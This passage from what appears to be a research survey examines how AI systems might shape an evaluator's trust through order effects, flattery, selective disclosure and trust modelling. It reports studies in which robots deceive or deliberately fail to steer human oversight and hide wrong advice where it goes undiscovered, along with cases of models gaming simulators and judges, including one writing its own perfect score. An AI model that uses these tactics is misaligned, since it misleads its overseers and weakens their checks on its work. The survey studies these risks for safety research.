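If research costs almost nothing, L is close to 0 and the chance is 60%, as in the courtroom. If costs make the informer give up at 10%, the chance is 50%. Henry and Ottaviani prove that their model approaches the prosecutor's result as research costs and losses from delay go to zero. An assistant that decides when to hand over its work could do the same by running honest tests and stopping once the record looks just good enough.

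The evaluator can resist this if she has more power. If she can ask for more research, she holds out for stronger evidence than she needs, since she benefits from the research and doesn't pay for it. The informer then gives up sooner because approval is harder to reach. Both sides gain if she instead commits in advance to a fixed, somewhat more lenient standard, which keeps the informer working for longer. Henry and Ottaviani compare this with American drug regulation after 1962, when the Food and Drug Administration gained the authority to set standards for each stage of testing.

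*Beeps* (Ely, 2017) covers facts that change over time and that only the sender can see. The sender can steer each decision by choosing what to reveal and when. In *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2023), evidence takes effort for the sender to produce and for the receiver to take in, and persuasion can then fail completely. When the effort is very small, the outcome can be anything from the prosecutor's ideal to full disclosure.

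Limited attention also makes order matter to a rational evaluator. Suppose the accountant starts at even odds and accepts the program as soon as she is 70% sure of it. She can run two tests. The program will pass one, which triples the odds, and fail the other, which divides them by three. If she starts with the test it passes, she reaches 75%, accepts the program and never sees the failure. If she starts with the test it fails, she falls to 25%, then returns to 50% and doesn't accept. Her decision depends on the order because the order determines which evidence she sees. An assistant that suggests which test to run first can exploit this, unless she allows for its choice.

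### When first impressions stick and when the latest evidence wins

Real evaluators also depart from Bayes' rule, and not always by giving too much weight to what they saw first. The standard account of order effects is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In their model, people adjust their belief up or down with each new piece of evidence, and the size of the adjustment depends on their current belief. The higher the belief, the further negative evidence can lower it.

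Suppose good evidence closes half the distance between the evaluator's belief and 1, while bad evidence cuts her belief in half. If she starts at 0.5 and sees the good evidence first, her belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375, whereas if she sees the bad evidence first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The later evidence has more influence on her final belief, which psychologists call recency. The opposite pattern, in which early evidence counts for more, is called primacy.

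Hogarth and Einhorn predicted recency, where later items get more weight, when people state an opinion after every item in a short, mixed series. They predicted primacy, where earlier items get more weight, when people judge a short and simple series only once, at the end, because the first item serves as their starting point. They also predicted primacy in long series, because people respond less to new items as the series goes on. If the evidence is complicated, people tend to work through it step by step even when they give only one verdict, which again favours recency. By this account, an accountant judging five turns of technical work would probably give the last turns extra weight, but a polished opening would be more likely to sway the verdict if the session lasted all afternoon.

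Evidence for recency effects has continued to appear. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, cite a study in which people who evaluated evidence in sequence often gave too much weight to the most recent outcome. The evidence that order can matter is stronger than the evidence about whether earlier or later items have more influence, so a learned update rule might reward flattering the overseer at the end instead of shaping their impression early.

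The evidence for anchoring is stronger. In the classic experiments, people who first consider an arbitrary high number give higher estimates of an unrelated quantity than people who first consider a low one. Many Labs, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in 36 samples, reproduced the effect strongly in 2014. However, those experiments measured numerical estimates made within minutes of the anchor, so they don't show that a charming message affects a rating an hour later.

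A third departure can make a first impression permanent. The economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag modelled it in 1999 as a tendency to misread evidence against what one already believes. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an assistant is careful or careless. Each observation points to the truth with probability θ. When an observation contradicts the view she currently favours, she mistakes it for support with probability q, without knowing it.

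If she currently favours the wrong view, the chance that her next observation will seem to support it is (1 − θ) + qθ. This is more than one half whenever

q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

Beyond that point, further evidence tends to strengthen her mistake. With θ = 0.6, this happens if she misreads more than one in six of the observations that contradict her belief. If she misreads 30% of them, she has a 44% chance of remaining wrong forever when her first observation is misleading, and a 9% chance when it is accurate. An evaluator who read every observation correctly would eventually reach the truth in both cases.

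The model doesn't specify a value of q for any real evaluator, so these figures show only what is possible. They do show why more evidence doesn't always correct a bad first impression.

### The same errors, seen early or late

To test an order effect cleanly, researchers show everyone the same evidence and change only its order. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) came close to this with a simulated AI system that identified insects and other arthropods in photographs. Each participant reviewed the same 40 images with the system's labels, 19 right and 21 wrong. Half saw all the correct labels first, and the others saw all the errors first. All participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five images and estimated the system's overall accuracy at the end.

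The researchers analysed 111 people. About half had at least a year of university coursework in entomology, and the rest knew little or nothing about it. For those with coursework, it made a large difference whether they saw the system's errors or its correct labels first. Those who saw the errors first started with low trust, and it stayed mostly low even though the system labelled everything in the later images correctly. One of them noticed the improvement but wrote that "by then I distrusted the system". Those who saw the correct labels first started with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared.

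The final accuracy estimates are better evidence of bias here than average trust over the session. Even someone who simply tracked the system's accuracy so far would report more trust, on average, if the good results came first. By the final estimates, everyone had seen the same 40 labels, but people with training still gave significantly higher estimates when the correct labels had come first. This is a primacy effect, whereas Hogarth and Einhorn's model might have led one to expect recency in a task where participants rated their trust repeatedly.

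The trained participants still noticed later failures after a good start, but a bad start was hard to undo. If this holds for longer conversations, an assistant has more to gain from avoiding a bad opening than from improving a decent one.

Novices trusted the system whether its errors came early or late, and they overestimated its accuracy. The researchers suggest that the novices couldn't recognise the errors. If so, early performance gave them no information, and the order of the errors could hardly have mattered. Novices were easier to mislead than the trained participants, but an assistant would have gained less with them by putting its successes first.

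### Trust that starts high

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how an AI advisor's record affects what people accept from it later. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with the advisor, a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. Each discussion lasted up to five minutes, and participants could change their answers.

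The first four chats established the advisor's record. In the main comparison, it was either right in all four or wrong in all four, and in both cases it agreed with the participant's original answer in two of them. In the fifth chat, it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer. They also varied whether participants learned the correct answer after each chat.

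| Experiment | Correct answer shown after each chat | Question in the fifth chat | Switched after a perfect record | Switched after a record of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | One the participant was unsure of | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | One the participant was unsure of | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | One the participant had right and was sure of | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | One the participant had right and was sure of | 38% | 48% |

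A good record made the advisor much more persuasive when there was feedback, but made no detectable difference when there wasn't. The ten-point gap without feedback, shown in the last row, could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The first two experiments used 123 and 128 students at different times, so another difference between the groups might have explained the contrast. The third experiment randomly assigned feedback among 420 students and showed the same pattern.

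Most of the effect of feedback is sensible learning. People who know that an advisor has been wrong four times in a row should discount its advice, and even then 61% of the unsure participants in the first experiment followed it. But a record of honest answers also helped the advisor mislead people afterwards. In the third experiment, the advisor was always wrong in the last chat, and participants had begun with an average of 95% confidence in the correct answer. After four honest chats with feedback, the advisor talked two thirds of them out of that answer.

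An assistant can build a reputation through accurate early work only if someone confirms that the work is accurate. Feedback on correctness guards against bad advice, but it also lets the assistant build up trust that it can use later. In these data, without such feedback, a good record would have brought almost no benefit under a reward model that tracked the evaluator's trust. Modelling her state would therefore have added little to the assistant's incentive to shape her early impressions, even though she was easy to persuade.

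The fourth experiment helps to explain why people followed an advisor with no confirmed record. Adults recruited online chatted with either an AI advisor or another participant told to argue for an answer, with feedback in every case. Across all the chats, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first chat, they switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time. After the AI had given four correct answers, they switched to its answer 90% of the time, which was not a significant increase.

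Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI systems and lose it rather than gain it, but their further analysis makes this less clear-cut. In the first chats used as the baseline, the AI had mostly argued for true answers, which may be easier to defend. When they compared chats in which the advisor was equally likely to be right, the switching rate was 74% in the first chat, 90% after a perfect record, and 55% after a record of two right and two wrong. The gain was therefore nearly as large as the loss, but this comparison was exploratory, and the gain was only marginally significant when the baseline was chosen differently. People seem to rely on an AI advisor before it has earned their trust, though a confirmed record may still increase their reliance.

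The experiments also show that what people report about an advisor can differ from how they treat it. Without feedback, participants in the second experiment rated the consistently wrong advisor as making more errors than the consistently right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet followed both equally. In the third experiment, people without feedback resisted false claims more than true ones during the first four chats but didn't carry this scepticism into the fifth. A designer who estimated b_t from a trust questionnaire could therefore mispredict the evaluator's decisions.

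In an exploratory analysis, flattery was the only persuasive strategy the researchers identified in the AI's first messages that predicted success. The odds of success were about two and a half times as high when the AI used it. The analysis controlled for several features of the participant's own first message, such as whether it expressed disagreement. However, the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed likely to agree.

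These results come from five short chats in one sitting, with no payment for correct answers. Earlier studies that Jones and colleagues discuss found that people could sometimes judge an adviser's quality without feedback. In one, advisers estimated the dates of historical events, so a wildly wrong date could reveal ignorance. An answer to a two-choice question gives no such clue, and a fluent explanation may hide the adviser's ignorance. The finding that records don't matter without feedback may therefore apply only when errors are hard to see.

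### How slowly beliefs change

Biswas and colleagues measured the update rule more directly. They asked 240 people to do three tasks with the same simulated AI assistant, which was right 30% of the time when finding grammar errors, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied. For each of ten items per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

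Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. To calculate the required change, the researchers estimated how firmly each person held an initial belief, based on how the person said one success or failure would alter it. Noise in those answers could make people seem to update less than they did, so the one-half figure is approximate, though it stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 under several ways of handling unreliable answers.

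Slow updating preserves first impressions. Suppose two users start 20 points apart, and each holds the initial belief as firmly as if it came from ten past results. After seeing the same ten new results, they would be 10 points apart if they followed Bayes' rule, but about 14 points apart if they moved only half as far as the rule requires each time. The first of the ten results would also count for about a third more than the last, so slow updating alone can produce a mild primacy effect.

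Impressions also carried over from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a belief 3 points higher at the start of the next, or 4 points in a simpler analysis. The researchers treat this as a departure from rationality because the tasks were unrelated. That may be too strict, since the participants were dealing with one assistant, and its skill at one task is at least weak evidence of its general quality. In either case, when an assistant impresses someone with easy work, some of the benefit is likely to last into harder work.

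People who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it answer, while those who were confident in their own ability were less likely to. In the experiment, they saw the correct answer even when they let the AI respond. An evaluator who stops checking a real assistant's work usually loses the evidence that would have corrected her beliefs about it. Lacking that evidence would then be a bigger problem than updating on it at half speed.

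### AI systems as evaluators

When a language model is the judge, its "impression" is the effect of earlier text on its verdict. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, found that persuasive wording inflated the scores AI judges gave to incorrect mathematical solutions. Earlier work they review found positional bias, where a judge's preference between two answers can depend on which one comes first.

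Positional bias is an order effect between two competing answers, and developers can detect it by swapping them. Early shaping happens within a conversation with one system, where later turns usually depend on earlier ones, so there is often nothing to swap. A closer test of early shaping would pair different openings with identical finished work, or give a judge the same test results in two different orders. A judge that scores each turn as it arrives and can see its own earlier scores might also anchor on them. Developers could measure this effect by comparing its scores with those of a second judge that hadn't seen the earlier scores.

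There is some indirect evidence that a language model's behaviour changes over a long exchange. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI advisor kept all five chats with a participant in its context. It abandoned the answer it had been told to defend in 0.8% of first chats and 9% of fifth chats. The researchers suggest that models may follow instructions less well as the context grows, though the increase may partly reflect which questions came last. The evidence is indirect because the advisor was arguing a case rather than judging one. An AI judge that drifted in the same way would apply its instructions less strictly towards the end of a session. The newer model in the fourth experiment, which used a revised set of questions, never abandoned its answer in 702 chats, so developers would need to measure this drift separately for each judge they use.

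## Agents that model another party's changing trust or attitude

A system that could estimate an evaluator's current state might influence her more effectively. Several research groups have built agents that estimate a person's state and compared them with agents that don't. Most of these agents try to persuade a listener or work alongside a person, and nobody rates them. The experiments therefore show what an agent can do with such an estimate, but they are only indirect evidence about training on ratings.

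### A persuader that tracks its listener

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained small language models to change another language model's mind. The persuader argues for a claim, such as that a higher minimum wage will increase unemployment, and the listener starts out opposed. Each speaks three times. After each reply, the listener reports how much it agrees with the claim and with the opposite claim, both on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers ask about both because language models sometimes agree with two contradictory claims. The agreement score is

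S = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8

The main reward for a turn is the change in S that follows it, divided by the largest change possible in that direction. A rise from 0.25 to 0.5 earns 0.33, because S could have risen by 0.75, while a rise from 0.75 to 1 earns 1. Each turn is rewarded only for its own shift, so training doesn't directly reward a turn for making a later shift easier. But rewarding changes in the listener's state encourages influence even when training optimizes only one step ahead, as in the three-turn example.

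Two additions give the persuader a model of its listener. The persuader first writes three objections the listener might hold. A small neural network, the attitude predictor, then reads the conversation so far and estimates how much the listener agrees with each objection. The persuader is given both the objections and the estimates before it writes its next turn. The predictor picked the exact level of agreement 60% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

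Together, the additions raised the average agreement shift from 14.60 to 17.48 percentage points for one persuader with three billion parameters, and from 21.76 to 24.35 for another. These averages cover three sets of topics and three listeners, only one of which was used in training. The additions helped in all six comparisons with that listener, but in only seven of the twelve with the other two. The attitude predictor learned from the training listener's answers, so it may have misjudged one or both of the others.

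A narrower comparison isolates the effect of the attitude predictor. The table gives average shifts for the first persuader with the familiar listener, all after reinforcement learning.

| What the persuader sees | Average agreement shift |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 14.70 |
| Also the possible objections | 11.86 |
| Also the objections and predicted attitudes | 19.19 |
| Also the objections and the listener's real attitudes | 19.42 |

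The objections alone made the persuader less effective, so the gain came from knowing which objections the listener held. The predictions were almost as useful as the listener's own answers. The model of the listener helped only after reinforcement learning with a reward for persuasion had taught the persuader to use it. Before that training, the persuader's average shift was 8.44 without the additions and 8.18 with them. The model of the listener also helped more in longer conversations. Over ten turns, the persuader without it stopped making progress, while the persuader with it finished 10.64 points ahead.

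Every trained version in the table earned its reward by changing the listener's mind, so the comparison tests the effect of the persuader's knowledge but not the effect of the reward. To test the reward, researchers would need to give two persuaders the same information and reward only one of them for agreement. The next section covers work closer to this test, with rewards taken from a simulated user's mood.

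More persuasion doesn't necessarily mean more manipulation, either. Compared with the untrained model, the full version made concessions and answered objections in advance more often, and it relied less on rhetoric. All its listeners were language models. People took part only by reading 100 of the conversations and guessing the listener's final attitude, and they guessed correctly 78% of the time.

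Modelling the listener may matter less when the listener is human. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, asked people and o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target lacked some facts. If it learned all of them, it would prefer a proposal the persuader didn't want, so the persuader had to reveal some facts and hold back others. In one condition the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the other it had to ask or guess.

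When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 did very well if it could see the target's knowledge and values, and no better than chance if it couldn't. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. With human targets, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, significantly so when it could see the target's knowledge and values. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed through means such as rhetoric, without planning around the other person's beliefs. An assistant could presumably win over an evaluator in the same way. Developers are still adding this kind of planning. The agent in *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) estimates a listener's desire and belief before choosing a persuasive strategy.

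### A robot that plans around trust

Robotics researchers built agents of this kind years earlier. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) studied a robot arm that clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm reaches for an object, a person can let it continue or pick up the object herself. The team scores 1 point for each bottle the robot clears, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It loses 4 points if the robot drops the can and 9 if it drops the glass, but nothing if it drops a bottle. The team scores nothing for an object the person picks up.

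If she thinks the robot will succeed with probability p, letting it take the glass is worth 3p − 9(1 − p) to her. This is positive only when p is above 3/4. The threshold for the can is 2/3, and she loses nothing if the robot fails with a bottle. Her trust therefore matters most for the glass.

The researchers used a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a decision problem where the agent cannot see part of the current state and plans with probabilities instead. In their trust-POMDP, the hidden part is the person's trust θ, on a scale from 1 to 7. It changes according to

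θ_{t+1} = α_e θ_t + β_e + noise

where e is what just happened, such as a success with a bottle. The researchers estimated α_e and β_e from the answers of 222 people online. This is an update rule like f, with trust as the evaluator state. A second rule gives the chance that the person will step in, given her trust and the object. The robot revises its estimate of her trust after each turn and chooses the actions with the highest expected team score.

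The comparison robot, which Chen and colleagues call myopic, had the same reward, but its model assumed that a person's readiness to step in never changes. It reached for the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last.

In an online experiment, 201 people watched videos of one of the two robots and chose when to step in. Those who watched the robot with the trust model stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In an experiment with a real robot and 20 people, interventions fell by 71% for the glass, and nobody stepped in for the can. Team scores were significantly higher with the trust model in both experiments.

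Adding a model of trust was enough to make the robot start by building trust, although its reward contained no term for trust. This happened even though the trust model predicted people's choices only slightly better than the simpler model did (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40). The robot used the trust model to work out in advance that it should start with the bottles. A robot that learned by trial and error over whole tasks could presumably find the same order without a trust model, since that order leads to higher scores.

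### When fewer interventions are a good sign

The robot never dropped anything in the two experiments, so every intervention was unnecessary. Fewer interventions meant people's decisions better matched what the robot could do. The trust-POMDP robot reached for the glass after people had seen it succeed several times. Average trust over the session did not differ significantly between the two robots, which suggests that this timing was important.

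With a less reliable robot, the same fall in interventions could be harmful. Suppose the robot always clears the bottles but succeeds with the glass only 60% of the time. Letting it take the glass is worth −1.8 points on average, so the person should step in, but three easy successes make her less likely to. A robot that has an accurate estimate of its failure rate and maximises the team's score would gain nothing by encouraging this. A robot that overestimates its reliability would build up her trust and so remove the check that could have prevented an accident. A robot rewarded for finishing without interruptions would gain from her trust however often it dropped things. The payroll assistant could cause a similar problem if a few easy repairs persuade the accountant not to test a difficult one.

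Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that dropped the glass 90% of the time. The best plan was to reach for the glass first, while the person was most likely to stop it. They then let the robot fail on purpose and reduced the reward for clearing bottles. With these changes, the robot reached for the can first, to find out how much the person trusted it. If she let it continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles, so that she would trust it less and take the glass herself.

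This plan scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a robot that maximised trust. It made the person's oversight of the dangerous step more effective, but it did so by giving her a false impression of how well the robot handles bottles. So the number of interventions is a poor measure of honesty or safety unless we also know how often the robot actually fails at each task.

### Exploiting what people assume

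The robot and the person shared a score in those experiments. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), the robot and the person can have different goals, and the person doesn't know the robot's goal. She infers it from the robot's actions, assuming that the robot is pursuing its goal and isn't trying to influence her.

In one example, a robot and a person set a table over two rounds. Both earn a point for every plate on the table, whoever carried it. Carrying n plates in a round costs the robot 0.2n² and the person 0.25n². If she knows the robot's costs, the robot carries two plates in each round, and it scores 2.4 while she scores 4. But the robot can instead bring one plate and then stop. She concludes that carrying plates is hard for it and brings two herself. The robot then scores 2.8 and she scores 2.

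Suspicion protects her only if she already knows something about the robot. When she has good reason to think carrying is easy for it and realises it might mislead her, its best option is to carry all four plates. When she has little idea how hard carrying is for the robot, it can mislead her even if she knows it is taking her beliefs into account.

Losey and Sadigh also had ten volunteers balance a simulated pendulum with a virtual robot. The robot's goals were to keep the pendulum upright and to get the person to take part. In some trials it deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start. The volunteers then did more of the work, and the pendulum spent less time upright. They rated their agreement that the robot wanted the pendulum upright at 3.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.60 when the robot always helped. Yet they felt they understood the robot about equally well in both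 cases.

Their suspicion was partly justified, because the robot did have a second goal. The researchers had written the unbalancing behaviour by hand, so the study shows that people can misread such behaviour, but not that a planner would discover it. A planner did find something similar in a simulation where a robot and a person push a table. The robot first pushed the table the wrong way so that the person would take over, which improved the outcome for both. When the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, this strategy could do worse than simply helping.

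### Remedies that reward trust

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that scouts buildings for threats and advises a teammate whether to wear protective gear. It compares two assumptions about how people act when they distrust the robot. If they ignore its advice and use their own judgement, the robot's best plan contains no manipulation. If they do the opposite of what it recommends, its best plan is to give deliberately wrong advice when trust is low, which lowers trust further. This works because someone who reliably does the opposite is as easy to steer as someone who obeys. The task and the rule for updating trust were the same in both cases, so the robot's manipulation resulted from the assumption about how people behave.

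As a remedy, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for gaining trust. The bonus shrank as the mission went on. It removed most of the wrong advice, but not at the last building, where there was little future trust to gain. It also lowered the team's score when trust started low.

The bonus worked because the researchers defined a gain in trust as the robot's advice matching the actual threat, so the bonus rewarded correct advice. If a confident manner could also raise trust, a bonus for trust would reward that manner too.

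Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, tried a similar remedy in a simulated card game called Cheat. An opponent puts cards face down and claims they are all one rank. The robot knows whether the claim is true and advises its teammate whether to challenge it. The teammate sees the cards only if she challenges, so her trust can change only then. The table shows how often the robot successfully used reverse psychology on a distrustful teammate under each of three rewards.

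| Reward | Cards revealed | Cards stay face down | Accuracy of the teammate's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team performance only | 3,484 | 454 | 0.74 |
| Performance plus trust | 1,338 | 1,547 | 0.68 |
| Performance plus trust, but only when trust is low | 192 | 1,468 | 0.63 |

The robot's trick is to give wrong advice that its distrustful teammate will reject. When the opponent is cheating, the robot advises against a challenge, the teammate challenges anyway, and the revealed cards show that the advice was wrong. When the opponent is honest, the robot recommends a challenge, the teammate declines, and nobody finds out that the advice was wrong. The last reward cut total use of the trick by more than half, but the robot used it over three times as often where the teammate couldn't discover it.

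This looks like a failure for oversight, although Yu and colleagues regard it as a good balance between performance and trust. The reward penalises only deception that reduces trust in the robot. Using an evaluator's trust as a training signal has the same weakness whenever she can't check the work.

These simulations did not test either remedy on people. Later work has focused on measuring how trust changes. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) fitted a model with trust as a hidden variable to the choices of 16 people who worked with a simulated hospital robot that failed a quarter of its deliveries. After a failure, high trust stayed high 88% of the time if the robot denied responsibility, 74% if it gave a long explanation and 67% if it apologised and promised to do better. Once trust was low, a denial never restored it, while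 a long explanation restored it 10% of the time.

A planner that used this model to maximise trust would deny its failures while people still trusted it. The researchers advise against false denials. The ranking is tentative because the study had only 16 participants. *When Robots Say No* (2025) also cites a review that found mixed results for all these responses.

### Hiding information when goals are shared

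One alternative is to give the assistant the person's own goals. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that this removes some reasons to hide information from the person but leaves others. In the paper's model, the person and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, and each may see only part of what happens. The assistant interferes with the person's observations if it could have given her a more informative view while having the same effects on the world.

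Shared goals can remove the incentive to hide failures. In one example, an assistant tries to install software and succeeds half the time. It can switch on logging before it tries. The person then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation worked and averages 0.5. An assistant that shares her goals therefore does best by switching on logging. By contrast, Lang and colleagues showed that standard RLHF can give an assistant an incentive to suppress error messages.

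An assistant with private information may still have a good reason to hide something. Suppose a person asks for a list of available software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work on her machine. If it can't tell her, the best it can do is remove the others from the list. If she knows how the assistant chooses the versions, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. The assistant provably has no need to hide anything when it can communicate freely with her.

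The assistant may also interfere to learn what she wants. In another example, she has to choose between two computers of the same type, and the assistant makes one look like a different type to find out which type she prefers. Knowing her preference helps it choose for her later, but it learns this by showing her something false. Here too, it has no need to interfere if she and the assistant can tell each other what they know.

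The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that a person picks the better setting with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the expected difference in value. Because the summary omits the size of the difference, d is always 4, and she gets an average value of 3.93. With the manual, she often chooses wrongly when the difference is only 1, which lowers her average to 3.86.

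How much the assistant should leave out depends on how error-prone the person is. In a simulated shopping game with five products, the assistant's best policy with a person who chose almost at random was to hide four of them, which amounts to choosing for her, even though it had less information about the products than she did. An assistant that underestimated a person's judgement could therefore take decisions away from her while trying to help.

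Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could disclose any interference and let users override it. An accountant who gets a short summary of the tests could then ask for the full log.

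## Language models trained on a simulated user's changing state

The agents in the previous section chose actions using an estimate of a person's state. Several research groups now train language models on a reward taken from such a state. The model talks with a user simulator, a second language model that plays a user and keeps a running score of how that user feels, and that score is the reward. Because this reward predicts a rating from an explicit b_t, this training is the closest existing test of whether tracking an evaluator's state teaches a system to influence that state.

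These studies fall short of a full test in two ways. First, the evaluator is a simulated user, so the update rule is however another language model follows its instructions. Second, the aim is comfort rather than oversight. The accountant needs to find out whether her payroll program works, but someone who has just lost a job may be well served by a reply that only makes them feel better. Because the replies are meant to improve the user's mood, an improvement can't count as manipulation on its own. We can learn about manipulation from these studies only where something other than the user's mood shows whether a reply was right.

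### A mood score as the reward

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to support people in distress. Their simulator plays 500 invented characters. Each has a personality, a troubling event to talk about and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise. After every reply, the simulator works through a fixed list of questions about what the reply means, whether it fits the hidden intention and how the character feels about it. It then raises or lowers an emotion score between 0 and 100 by at most 10 points, and writes the character's next message in a tone that fits the new score. The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100.

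Replies add to or subtract from a running score, so five points gained at turn one still count at the end unless a later reply loses them. The simulator also uses the current score when it rates the next reply, so a high mood score might lead to higher ratings later. Wang and colleagues do not report whether this happens.

Training raised the model's average score on the researchers' benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, close to the 82.4 of the best commercial model they tested. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. These figures are for a version that writes out its reasoning before each reply. A version trained the same way but without that step averaged 61.7. Mathematics and coding scores barely changed.

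The benchmark uses new characters, but DeepSeek-V3 plays the characters in both training and testing. The jump to 79.2 therefore shows that training is very good at raising this simulator's score. It is weaker evidence that a person would feel better, and almost no evidence about whether the replies were true or wise.

### Whether the design limits reward hacking

Wang and colleagues claim that their design limits reward hacking because the simulator derives each score from explicit reasoning about the character, whereas an ordinary reward model produces a number nobody can interpret. They also argue that a wide range of characters makes it harder to exploit a single taste, and they show that the improvement did not come from longer replies.

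The scores are "verifiable" only in the sense that anyone can read the reasons behind them; nobody checks whether the reply deserved the score. For example, if the model makes a simulated user feel better by wrongly telling her she was blameless, her score still counts as verifiable.

Wang and colleagues' data on what the model learned can support a less favourable reading than theirs. Over training, replies that praised the user became much more common and replies that showed deep empathy became about eight times as common, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. They consider this a success because the reward kept the model from using advice as a low-effort shortcut. But half of the 500 training characters want something of that kind: 66 want a critical analysis of the problem, 66 want help to reflect on themselves, 60 want to understand why other people acted as they did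 and 58 want useful advice. A model that gave the characters what they wanted would presumably analyse and advise more often. The researchers note elsewhere that their standard simulator may react well to general encouragement even when it doesn't fit the character's goal, so the model may have used encouragement as a shortcut instead.

The researchers also built a stricter simulator that reveals less about itself and responds well only when a reply addresses the character's goal. It reacted positively to 33% of test replies, compared with 52% for the standard simulator. Training against it gave worse results. The reasoning version scored 66.4 instead of 79.2 on the standard benchmark, and 44.7 instead of 59.6 when the stricter simulator played the test characters. The researchers suspect that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. Making an evaluator harder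 to please is therefore not a dependable fix, at least for a model this small.

Other work has found models exploiting simulators and judges directly. In a crude case, *OdysSim* (2026) trained a model to behave like a person in social role-play, with another language model as judge, and the model began writing into the dialogue that its relationship score should be perfect. A detector found this in 20% to 25% of outputs, and a penalty brought the rate close to zero. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compared two settings of one user simulator while training agents to complete tasks. When the simulator's replies were nearly the same every time, the agent earned a high training reward while its real competence at the tasks fell. More varied replies prevented this. RLVER uses "deterministic" to describe how the score follows from the simulator's reasoning, not how little the replies vary, but the *LOGIGEN* result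 still counts against the idea that a consistent simulator is a safe one. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) adds that simulators sometimes agree with the trained model's mistakes, so training can favour approval over success.

### Rewarding each change in the user's state

RLVER scores a conversation once, at the end. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also rewards changes along the way. Its simulator rates how upset the user is (a) and how good the relationship is (t), each from 0 to 100. After each of the model's replies, the simulator writes a short reflection and then changes both numbers, normally by no more than 8 points. In each of the 2,222 scenarios, the model has to comfort someone (support), hold a boundary under pressure (defence), make up for its own mistake (repair) or get to know a stranger (charm).

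The final score for a conversation is 0 if the user's state has not moved, +100 if it has reached a realistic good outcome for that scenario and −100 if it has reached a clear failure. During training, the reply at turn τ also earns a reward for its own effect:

r_τ = (a_{τ−1} − a_τ)/200 + (t_τ − t_{τ−1})/200

Adding these rewards over a conversation of T turns cancels every intermediate value, because each one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

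r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T = (a_0 − a_T + t_T − t_0) / 200

Suppose a user's upset score falls from 75 to 45 and her relationship score rises from 15 to 35. The rewards for each turn add up to (30 + 20)/200 = 0.25. If the model first let her upset climb to 95, it would lose 0.1 on the way up and regain it on the way down, so it could not gain by provoking her and then soothing her. The total, like the final score, depends only on where she starts and ends. Tracking each turn therefore adds no new total for the model to maximize. Its main effect is to give the model earlier feedback on which replies changed the user's state.

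Zhu and colleagues credit each turn with its own change but not with the changes that follow. Suppose a charming opening lowers the user's upset by 10 points and the effect wears off at turn two. The rewards total zero, but turn one gets +0.05 and turn two gets −0.05, so training reinforces the opening and discourages whatever the model wrote next. The later loss would remove the reward for a passing good impression only if it also counted against turn one.

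*MICA* (2026), another method for emotional-support dialogue, does count later results when it rewards earlier replies. It reports that this discourages replies that please the user immediately but end the conversation early or unsettle it. But this would also reward an opening reply for any lasting trust it wins.

### What centring changes

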